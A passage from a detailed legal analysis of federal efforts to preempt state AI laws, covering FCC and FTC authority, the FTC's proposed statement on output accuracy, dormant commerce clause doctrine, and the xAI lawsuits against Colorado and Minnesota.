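The Supreme Court has also made it harder for an agency to extend an old statute to new subjects. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The FCC could have argued that the Communications Act was ambiguous and could be read to cover some AI services, and a judge who preferred another reading might have had to accept the FCC's. The Court abandoned this rule in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

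Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must also point to clear authorisation from Congress. Control over AI development would very likely qualify. Bullock reported that almost all specialists agree the Communications Act gives the FCC no authority to regulate AI.

Lawrence Spiwak is among them, although he strongly supports preempting state AI laws. In a paper that Bullock quoted, Spiwak judged the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". His view deserves more weight here than the attorneys general's, because they were defending their own states' laws. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, which opposes the administration on this subject, reached essentially the same conclusion.

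After the order, a senator asked FCC chairman Brendan Carr about preemption. Carr said the FCC would open the proceeding but was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. His deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list, and neither the list nor the proceeding seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The older wireline inquiry did produce something. In June 2026, the FCC (2026) announced four proposals:

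- to presume that a state or local government has broken section 253 if it takes more than 120 days to process an application;
- to limit fees to the government's actual costs;
- to count payments in kind towards the fee limits;
- to stop governments from imposing extra requirements because a line may also carry other services.

None of the four proposals would preempt state AI laws. The FCC took up INCOMPAS's requests for permit deadlines and for protection of lines that carry several services, but it did not propose acting on the request about AI laws. It was still reviewing complaints about particular state and local requirements, however, and might open proceedings to preempt some of them. The FCC's *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America* (2026) set 5 November as the deadline for the last round of comments.

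Opponents had filed comments in both original dockets. EPIC, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press told the FCC in December 2025 that Congress had given it no jurisdiction to preempt state AI laws, and EPIC filed again on its own in January, according to EPIC (2026). In the wireless docket, 19 states submitted a second joint filing (California and other states, 2026). The state filings had some Republican support. Tennessee and Utah both have Republican attorneys general, and Tennessee signed both filings while Utah signed the first.

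### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC is in a better position than the FCC because it already has authority over AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. The FTC has recently used Section 5 against companies that made deceptive claims about AI products, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in its comments.

As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used section 5's ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under Lina Khan, its chair during the Biden administration, the FTC said in published guidance that selling or using racially biased algorithms would be unfair or deceptive, but it did not try to preempt any state law on that basis.

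In the order, Trump also asked the FTC for a policy statement, in which an agency announces how it intends to use an existing power. Such a statement does not bind courts and generally cannot preempt a state law by itself. The FTC can make binding rules about deceptive practices through a separate, slower procedure, but Trump did not ask for a rule.

A policy statement can still have practical effects. The FTC could bring a case based on its theory, the Justice Department could cite the statement when it sues a state, and a company could raise it as a defence against state enforcement. In each case a judge would have to decide whether the theory is correct. Some companies might also change their products to avoid an investigation, in which case no judge would consider the theory.

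The FTC published the proposal, its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July, almost four months late. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC argued that AI companies have spent years advertising their products as tools that give the best answer they can. A company may therefore deceive users if it steers its model's answers towards some other goal without telling them.

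The FTC reasoned that a company would break section 5 by obeying a state law that made it steer its model in this way. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) therefore called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Courts look for implied preemption when Congress has not expressly overridden state law, and section 5 contains no express override. They usually find a conflict if nobody can comply with both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

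The FTC weakened its own case on the first test. In a passage that appears in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC conceded that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by clearly disclosing that its model gives priority to goals that users did not request and would not expect. A company that does this can obey both the state and the FTC, so the two laws would be incompatible only if the state prohibited the disclosure. The second test gives the FTC little more help, since Congress wrote the ban on deception to stop companies from misleading people, and an honest notice serves that purpose.

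Bullock also thought the wording of Colorado's original act weakened the claim that it forced models to give false answers. The act covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it could have that effect only if some other valid law already prohibited the true answer. None of its provisions required a company to produce untruthful outputs, and its extensive disclosure duties would make deception less likely. Bullock thought the act was a bad law but still expected states to win this argument in court.

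The FTC's theory looks more reasonable when a developer advertises a credit-scoring model to lenders as the most accurate available, but has told nobody that it removed a variable that helps predict defaults to reduce racial disparities. The scores are then less accurate than the advertisement implies, and a court could well find this deceptive. But the deception lies in the advertisement, which the developer can correct while still complying with Colorado's law.

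The theory would also put federal laws in conflict. Federal civil rights law has long made employers liable for some hiring practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even without any intent to discriminate. If adjusting a hiring model to avoid this were deceptive in itself, employers would violate the federal ban on deceptive practices by complying with civil rights law.

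The FTC's main example was Colorado's act, but Governor Polis had signed a replacement on 14 May, before the FTC published its proposal. Broadband Breakfast described the new law as based on notices. The FTC still referred to the "recently revised" act, though it is hard to see how a duty to notify people would force a company to alter a model's answers.

Even a final FTC statement would have little effect on the frontier AI laws. SB 53 does not dictate a model's answers. The FTC also saw no problem with blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). The safety refusals that developers build into their models should therefore mostly fall outside this theory.

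Many organisations filed comments on 31 July, the deadline. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law could be a deceptive practice, and that it had no authority to preempt state laws in any case. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The ACLU (2026) also submitted comments, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) sent a letter on behalf of 21 attorneys general. Tennessee and Utah, which had opposed the FCC's inquiry, did not join the letter.

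In joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) agreed that the FTC could not preempt laws that Congress had left alone, but put a First Amendment objection first. They argued that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vague terms would let officials pressure companies informally. The FTC could not answer this objection just by dropping its preemption claim, because the objection applies even if no state law is involved.

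The FTC had said the comments would help it write a final policy. Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" on 29 November.

### Who can sue, and when

States had little to sue over on the day Trump signed the order, although Wiener had promised to take the administration to court. A federal court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury or faces one soon. Trump had told officials to draw up a list, open a proceeding and write a policy statement, and none of this had yet harmed a state. States usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a final agency action. No agency had acted, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under that act. Bonta's decision to wait for something he could challenge was therefore sound legal practice.

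Section 9 creates another obstacle because it tells officials to carry out the order consistently with applicable law. Government lawyers can therefore answer an early challenge by saying that nobody will take an illegal step. That defence does not always succeed. In 2017, Trump ordered officials to withhold grants from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. San Francisco and Santa Clara County persuaded a judge to block that part of the order before the government had withheld any money from them. An appeals court agreed in 2018 that it was unconstitutional, despite similar wording about applicable law. But the two local governments had good reason to think they were targets. California could not be as sure in December 2025, because the signed order did not mention SB 53 and Commerce had not identified any state laws as onerous.

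Later steps by the agencies would give states different opportunities to sue. If the FCC issued a final order preempting state laws, states could challenge it directly in a federal appeals court. They can do little about a proposed FTC statement, and even a final one might impose too little legal obligation to count as an injury. A state might have to wait until a company or the Justice Department relied on the statement in a case. Bullock also noticed a possible gap in Colorado, where the governor had wanted Congress to preempt the state's law. If the state's attorney general had declined to fight the FTC over that law, perhaps nobody else would have had standing to do so.

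The federal government can sue a state more easily than private parties can. A general statute lets the United States sue in federal district court, and states have no immunity from such suits. Congress has not specifically authorised suits against state AI laws, but the Justice Department probably does not need it to. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the government challenged a state immigration law without such authorisation, relying on judges' traditional power to issue injunctions, and the Supreme Court ruled for it on three of the four provisions. The Supremacy Clause does not itself give anyone a right to sue, as the Court confirmed in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015).

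The limits of the federal government's power to sue states over their laws remain uncertain. When the Biden administration sued Texas over its 2021 abortion law, Texas argued that the United States had no right to bring the case, and the Supreme Court dismissed it without deciding that question. Texas had left enforcement to private citizens, so it was unclear whom a judge should order to stop enforcing the law. SB 53 would not raise this problem because California's attorney general enforces it.

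The Task Force would still need a legal ground for its lawsuits. Section 3 suggests that some state laws conflict with "existing Federal regulations", but Bullock doubted that this argument would work against many of the intended targets, because the federal government has regulated AI so little. A policy statement from the FTC would not supply the missing regulation. Bullock also pointed out that a company facing a costly and plausibly preempted law could sue without the Justice Department, and in December 2025 knew of no company that had sued over the best-known state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI later sued over Colorado's act, as did the Justice Department, but Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled.

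## Whether state AI laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce

Section 3 of the order lists burdens on interstate commerce first among the grounds for the Task Force's lawsuits. This ground suits the administration because it requires no federal AI statute or regulation. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long read that grant as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause. Carson, of ARI, thought the order's use of it was flimsy. He was probably right about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the case law gives challengers more room to argue than the laws' defenders suggested.

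### The three strands of the doctrine

The doctrine's core rule is that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state competitors to protect its own businesses. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Court refused to enforce New York laws that kept out milk bought from out-of-state farmers for less than the minimum price New York guaranteed its own farmers. The laws worked like a tariff because they took away the advantage of farmers who could produce milk more cheaply.

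The doctrine also limits a state's power to regulate commerce beyond its borders. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law requiring out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states. Lawyers later disagreed about whether this reasoning invalidated almost any law that in practice controls business in other states, or little more than price rules like Connecticut's.

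Finally, a law that treats everyone alike can still fail a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which meant building a $200,000 packing plant it didn't need. The Court ruled for the company. It said an even-handed law serving a legitimate local interest survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will accept depends on the kind of local interest and on whether the state could protect it as well with less effect on other states.

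### The argument from Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, published the best-known version of the case against state AI laws three months before the order. Bullock presumed that the order's reference to interstate commerce meant this argument. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, conceded that few state AI proposals openly discriminate, so they relied on the other two strands. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

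1. Developers build a model for a national market, so a state that regulates development imposes costs far outside its borders.
2. Developers cannot easily escape those costs by leaving the state, making a separate version for it or charging customers more.
3. The laws mainly require procedures and paperwork, which do little to make the state's residents safer.
4. The costs are therefore likely to be clearly excessive in relation to the local benefits.

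They supported the second step with the example of open-source models, which anyone can download and build on. New York's bill covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer in Washington State could therefore be liable when another company used its model for a service in New York, even if the developer had prohibited use there. Developers also could not publish a safety protocol that dealt only with risks in New York, or raise the price of the free versions that many AI products have.

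On the third step, they argued that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release something dangerous. A small company might also neglect routine safety problems while it wrote assessments of catastrophic ones.

The point about open-source models is good, but the evidence about cost is much weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy cited a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5% under Europe's privacy law, but that law covers businesses of almost every kind. The largest compliance figure they gave, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year, was an estimate of local government agencies' costs under AB 1018, a separate California bill about automated decisions. They gave no estimate for the RAISE Act.

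They were also criticizing the RAISE Act as it stood before Governor Hochul signed it, which covered developers based on how much they spent on training. The final law uses a revenue threshold that exempts most of the start-ups Andreessen Horowitz was worried about.

### LawAI's reply and what the Supreme Court decided

Bullock responded for LawAI with three points. First, the Supreme Court held in 2023 that state laws are generally safe under the doctrine unless they purposely discriminate against outsiders. Second, the Court in *Pike* distinguished the cantaloupe rule in that case from safety legislation, a field where "the propriety of local regulation has long been recognized". Third, whether the RAISE Act makes anyone safer is a policy question that New York's legislature had already answered. Bullock called the commerce clause argument "legally meritless" in November, and softened this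 to "legally dubious" after further research.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) supports much of this reply, but not all of it. The case concerned Proposition 12, a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped stalls. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would initially fall on companies elsewhere. Producers estimated that they would have to invest $290 million to $348 million and that the cost of raising a pig would rise by 9.2%. They did not allege that the law discriminated against out-of-state companies. The Court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit by five votes to four.

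All nine justices rejected the theory that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls commerce outside the state. Five justices also joined the parts of Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in which he made discrimination the doctrine's main concern and told judges to use "extreme caution" before striking down laws that do not discriminate. But the justices divided over the balancing test in separate opinions.

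| Justices | Can judges weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return the case to the lower court |

Six justices kept the balancing test, and five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not think a judge could compare that burden with California's moral objection to cruelty.

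Bullock supported the third point by quoting Gorsuch's remark that policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives", but only three justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote Gorsuch needed, wrote that courts generally can weigh such different costs and benefits. A lower court may still find Gorsuch persuasive, but it doesn't have to follow him on this point.

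Perault and Ramaswamy also misread the case. They wrote that a majority had found the burden insufficient, but only four justices had, so they understated the support for their own side. They overstated that support when they wrote that the four dissenters would have struck down Proposition 12, because the dissenters would only have let the case continue.

Despite *Pike*'s remark about safety, a challenger can still try to prove that a state's safety law does not work, although courts give such laws considerable deference. The Supreme Court struck down Arizona's limit on train lengths in 1945 and Illinois's requirement for special truck mudguards in 1959. Both states had defended their rules as safety measures, but the Court ruled against them after evidence that the rules did little for safety or even made transport more dangerous.

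### What a challenger could still argue

A company with good evidence could bring a *Pike* claim against a state AI law, and Barrett's reasoning might help it. She objected to weighing dollars against a moral judgement, but SB 53 aims to prevent deaths and severe property damage, which are closer to the harms that courts already put a value on. She might still refuse to compare them with compliance costs, because nobody can say with much confidence how much a published safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

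A challenger could also argue that a state is regulating events entirely outside its territory. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished Proposition 12, which covers pork sold in California, from an Illinois securities law that directly regulated transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to Illinois. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's attempt to control the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, because those sales took place outside the state. *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a legal memo from the industry group American Innovators Network, cited this decision as evidence that limits on out-of-state regulation had survived. But the decision concerned prices, and it does not bind the federal courts in California or New York.

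Conflicting state rules might provide another argument. Arizona's train-length limit forced railways either to break up long trains at the border or to run short ones through other states too. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy ─ Part I* calls internet-related matters a natural fit for this line of cases, and it recognises the same worry in the leaked draft's complaint that the strictest states set national policy. The majority in *Ross*, however, said that a need for national uniformity had rarely been enough, and only where differing rules would impede the flow of goods.

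Other theories would require courts to go further beyond existing precedent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that laws like Proposition 12 might violate other parts of the Constitution, including the clause that restricts state taxes on imports and exports, but no other justice joined him. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) raised a similar question about state AI laws. The Cato Institute's *Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate test for state laws that structurally obstruct interstate commerce rather than merely burden it.

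### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act would fare

Neither law appears to favour local firms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so SB 53 falls heavily on the state's industry. Perault and Ramaswamy warned that large in-state companies might use regulation to hold back challengers from other states, and Anthropic did support SB 53. But the law's heavier duties apply to Anthropic, not to smaller challengers.

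New York has fewer frontier developers, so most of the companies its law burdens are based elsewhere. That alone does not make the law discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations in Maryland, even though the state had no oil producers, so the ban affected only out-of-state companies.

A hypothetical New York law might require safety frameworks from every frontier developer except those headquartered in the state. Bullock used a similar example and thought such a law would probably be unconstitutional. New York could hardly defend the exemption on safety grounds, because a developer's location doesn't affect how dangerous its models are. The state could achieve its legitimate aims by applying the same rule to every developer. A law requiring developers to have their models audited inside New York would also be risky,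 because it would resemble Arizona's order about packing cantaloupes.

The limit on regulating beyond a state's borders is a more serious problem for SB 53. The law identifies frontier developers by how much computing they use in training, wherever the training happens. It also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so a company in Seattle might have to report on work done entirely there. This reporting requirement is probably the part of the law most open to the argument that California is regulating beyond its borders.

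Even so, California would have to be able to regulate the company, and most developers of that size sell to Californians. Requiring a company to report on its work is also different from telling it how to do that work. The majority in *Ross* listed securities requirements and charity registration among the many kinds of state law with effects elsewhere, and did not think those effects made such laws invalid. A large company that did no business in New York or California, but whose open-source model others used there, would have a stronger case, though there are probably few American developers like that.

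Under the balancing test, a challenger would first have to show a substantial burden. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue spent $5 million a year, or 1% of its revenue, on complying with SB 53. The $5 million is an invented figure and probably too high for a law that mainly requires publishing and reporting. The pork producers alleged a 9.2% increase in farm costs and still failed to persuade four justices. A developer of that size must also have paying customers, so the argument that it has no price to raise doesn't work well.

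Chief Justice John Roberts would have counted wider harms to the market as well as compliance costs. He was troubled that Proposition 12 might force farmers to change their methods even if they did not want to sell in California. SB 53 has less of this effect because it lets developers choose their own precautions. A safety framework published for one state is public everywhere, but that does not force a developer to build a different model for other states. The two states' reporting deadlines differ, but a company can meet both by using the earlier one, which is inconvenient but a much smaller burden than rebuilding trains at a border.

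The claimed benefits are that officials learn about dangerous incidents sooner, employees can report risks without retaliation, and companies have to keep promises they might otherwise drop under competitive pressure. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has yet shown that it has prevented a serious accident.

Bullock observes that frontier developers already publish such protocols, so a law requiring them imposes little extra burden, though it may also achieve little. This still favours the state under *Pike*, because a challenger has to show that the burden clearly exceeds the benefits, which is difficult if the burden is small.

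The challenger could add that states have a less intrusive option. Perault and Ramaswamy wanted states to punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI within their borders. That is a reasonable alternative for most harms, but a poor one for an attack that kills more than 50 people, because the state would be acting after the deaths it wanted to prevent.

### Other legal opinion and the courts in 2026

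Lawyers outside the dispute have mostly doubted the broad argument against state AI laws, without ruling out every challenge. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that the order depends on an outdated view of the internet. In the 1990s a federal judge struck down New York's limits on online adult material partly because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now locate users and change a product state by state. According to the essay, there is little evidence that existing state AI laws discriminate or impose excessive burdens.

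That reasoning works for a chatbot feature that a company can switch off in one state, but less well for training a model, which happens once for all users. A better defense of the California and New York laws is that their demands are modest.

In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, a student article published by Vanderbilt's law school, Farlow agreed that none of the main state AI laws discriminates but still considered undue-burden claims a credible risk. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) is critical of such laws, but it read *Ross* as a significant retreat by the courts. It concluded that Congress and the executive branch would have to act instead, which comes close to admitting that litigation is a weak tool against these laws.

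Andreessen Horowitz has moved partly towards the same view. Its 2026 follow-up, *The Evidence Gap*, asked policymakers to give judges a better record of the burdens and benefits of state AI laws, and better tools for comparing them. If judges lack that evidence now, a challenger will struggle to prove that a burden is clearly excessive.

The Justice Department may also have trouble getting its cases heard. Companies that have lost money usually bring these cases, and a piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that courts should refuse to hear many of them when the executive branch sues, because the Constitution gives the power over interstate commerce to Congress. If a president could have non-discriminatory state laws struck down on this ground, he would gain influence over commerce at Congress's expense. Congress's refusal to pass a moratorium strengthens the objection. In *Ross*,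 the majority pointed out that pork producers had repeatedly failed to get a national rule from Congress before turning to the courts. But the objection would stop only the Task Force, and a developer could still sue on its own behalf.

No court appears to have applied the dormant commerce clause to a state AI law in 2026. xAI's lawsuit against Colorado included a commerce clause claim, but no judge ruled on it. In July the company sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that a federal judge let the state enforce the ban from 4 September while the case continued. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v.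 Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

AI Challenge Watch lists only one legal theory for that lawsuit, the First Amendment. xAI could have tried a commerce clause claim in Minnesota, where the 2025 drug-price decision binds federal judges. Its lawyers may have thought free speech was the better argument against a law about images.

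## Free speech, equal protection and the Colorado lawsuit

The Justice Department appears to have joined only one lawsuit against a state AI law since Trump signed the order. It argued that Colorado's law made companies discriminate, and did not rely on interstate commerce or preemption. No judge has ruled on that argument, because Colorado agreed not to enforce the law and then replaced it. Elon Musk's company xAI, which started the Colorado case, has used a free speech argument against AI laws in three states. That argument threatens SB 53 more than anything the department has filed.

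### xAI v. Weiser

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June. It brought six constitutional claims, most of them about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).

Its lawyers argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act". They said a state forces a company to express the state's opinions when it makes the company change its training data or its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). They relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. They also argued that Colorado's act interfered with users' right to receive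 information.

The comparison with a web designer suits xAI's chatbot, Grok, better than it suits software that scores loan applications, which is closer to what the act covered. The law is unsettled even for chatbots. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the choice to an AI system.

xAI's other claims are set out in Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The company said Colorado was regulating conduct outside the state, since xAI is organised in Nevada, has its headquarters in Palo Alto and has no Colorado office. It called the act too vague because terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were undefined, although the act did define that one. xAI also objected on equal protection grounds to an exemption for efforts to increase diversity. It asked for a permanent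 ban on enforcement, and for declarations that the act compelled speech and unduly burdened interstate commerce, among other faults, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April and took up only the equal protection claim. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said states may not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the department's statement mentioned neither the Task Force nor effects on other states.

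The department could also have supported xAI's commerce clause claim but did not. The simpler explanation is that no statute covers the commerce clause in the way a 1964 civil rights statute covers equal protection. That statute lets the Attorney General join a private lawsuit about equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. The department's silence might instead reflect doubts about the commerce clause theory.

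Weiser was running for governor as a Democrat, and StateScoop (2026) reported that he had indicated he would not enforce the act when it took effect. He and xAI asked the court to suspend the case, and the magistrate judge, Chung (2026), agreed in *Minute Order* on 27 April, three days after the department's motion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, the order barred Weiser from seeking penalties or opening an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop Colorado from enforcing the act while the lawsuit continued. xAI had until 28 days after Colorado adopted final rules for the act, or for any law that replaced it, to request the injunction.

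Colorado lost little by this. The act was not yet in force, its rules were unfinished, and the state had already postponed the act once, from February 2026 to June. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it did not start the effort to replace the act. A state working group had proposed a much narrower law on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the Senate passed it on 7 May, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Governor Polis signed it a week later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributed the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

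The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures. It focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision that went against them, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general has finished the rules by then.

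Industry and advocacy groups are now lobbying over those rules, which were still an interim draft at a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months before companies had to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

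*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was still pending in October. No judge appears to have ruled on any of its claims by early December. If Colorado adopts its rules on 15 December, for instance, xAI will have until 12 January to ask for an injunction, about when Weiser's successor takes office. xAI could still argue that the new notices compel speech. The Justice Department has less to argue, because the duty it objected to no longer exists.

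Mills describes enforcement as suspended even for the new law. Weiser's office seems to have read the agreement more narrowly, since it promised restraint in enforcing that law and would have little need to do so if it could not enforce it.

### Was Colorado requiring discrimination?

The department alleged that the act compelled companies to discriminate and also authorised them to, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The case stopped before Colorado had to file a defence. The steps below reconstruct the department's argument and give the best answer available to the state for each.

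1. *A state may not treat people differently because of race without a compelling reason and narrowly drawn means, and it needs a strong justification for doing so by sex.* Colorado would have to accept this. The Supreme Court applied the rule on race strictly in 2023, when it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

2. *The act made companies responsible for unintended differences in outcomes between groups.* Lawyers call such differences disparate impact. The act did reach them, but only where they were already unlawful, and it asked for reasonable care, not equal results.

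3. *A company can prevent such differences only by taking race or sex into account.* It might, for example, raise some applicants' scores. But a company can also correct faulty data, or drop a variable that does not predict job performance, and apply the change to everyone. The department could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Court ruled for firefighters after New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The Court decided that case under a federal employment statute, however, and did not rule on the Constitution.

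4. *A state that makes a company discriminate is as responsible as if it had done so itself.* This is generally correct, but it helps the department only if the act left companies no lawful alternative.

5. *By exempting algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, Colorado authorised racial preferences.* The exemption covered widening a pool of applicants or customers, which is different from choosing among them. Leaving something out of one law also does not make it legal under others, and federal civil rights law still applied. The department's best precedent is from 1967, when the Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that gave property owners a right to discriminate, because it encouraged them to do so.

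The challenge to the exemption was the stronger half of the case, because the exemption explicitly mentioned diversity. But a judge who agreed could have struck down only the exemption, which would have made the act stricter.

The claim that Colorado's law compels discrimination would have far wider consequences if a court accepted it. If a duty to avoid disparate impact is unconstitutional because it makes companies think about race, the federal rule against unjustified disparate impact in hiring is also in doubt. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this possibility in *Ricci*, but the Court has never adopted that view, and a trial judge would probably hesitate to be the first to do so.

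Advocates of state AI laws had prepared mainly for claims about interstate commerce and preemption, the grounds Trump named in the order. The equal protection claim was still foreseeable, because Trump had complained in the order about Colorado's treatment of protected groups.

The gap did not hurt the sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law regulates discrimination, so the sponsors would have learned almost nothing about their own prospects from a federal victory over Colorado.

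### What the Task Force has filed

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force in a memo to employees on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The memo listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for the Task Force's lawsuits, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reported that members were to come from the department's senior leadership offices, the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, and were to consult David Sacks about which laws to challenge. Dhillon's Civil Rights Division was not among those offices.

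That makes it harder to tell whether the Task Force was behind the Colorado intervention. Squire Patton Boggs called the intervention the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, but the Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had not shown it was enforcing the order in court.

Both accounts are defensible. The department asked a federal court to strike down a state AI law, and the head of its Civil Division, Brett Shumate, repeated the order's complaints about false results and ideological bias. But the department's announcement cited neither the order nor the Task Force, and it could have brought the claim without either. By June, the court had suspended the case and Colorado had repealed the act, so the department had no active challenge.

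The department made the connection to the order explicit on 18 August, when it filed a statement of interest in xAI's lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools. Such a statement lets the federal government give its views in a case without becoming a party. The statement invoked the December order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), but it is unclear whether the Task Force wrote it.

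In the statement, the department argued that Minnesota defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, and that the ban could therefore cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* points out that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. Federal law does not automatically preempt a state law that reaches further, so the broader definition alone did not give the judge a reason to strike down the ban.

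Minnesota's AI nudification ban was an awkward law for the administration to criticise. Legislators had passed it by a combined 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), and the state defended it as a response to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Sacks had said the administration would protect child safety laws. The filing supports Fairplay's prediction that the child safety exception would be unreliable, although the ban also protects adults.

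The trial judge refused xAI an injunction in September without discussing whether the ban was constitutional, AI Challenge Watch notes. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts usually consider a challenger's chances of winning before they grant such an order, so the judges may have seen some merit in xAI's free speech claim, but they have not made a final ruling on it.

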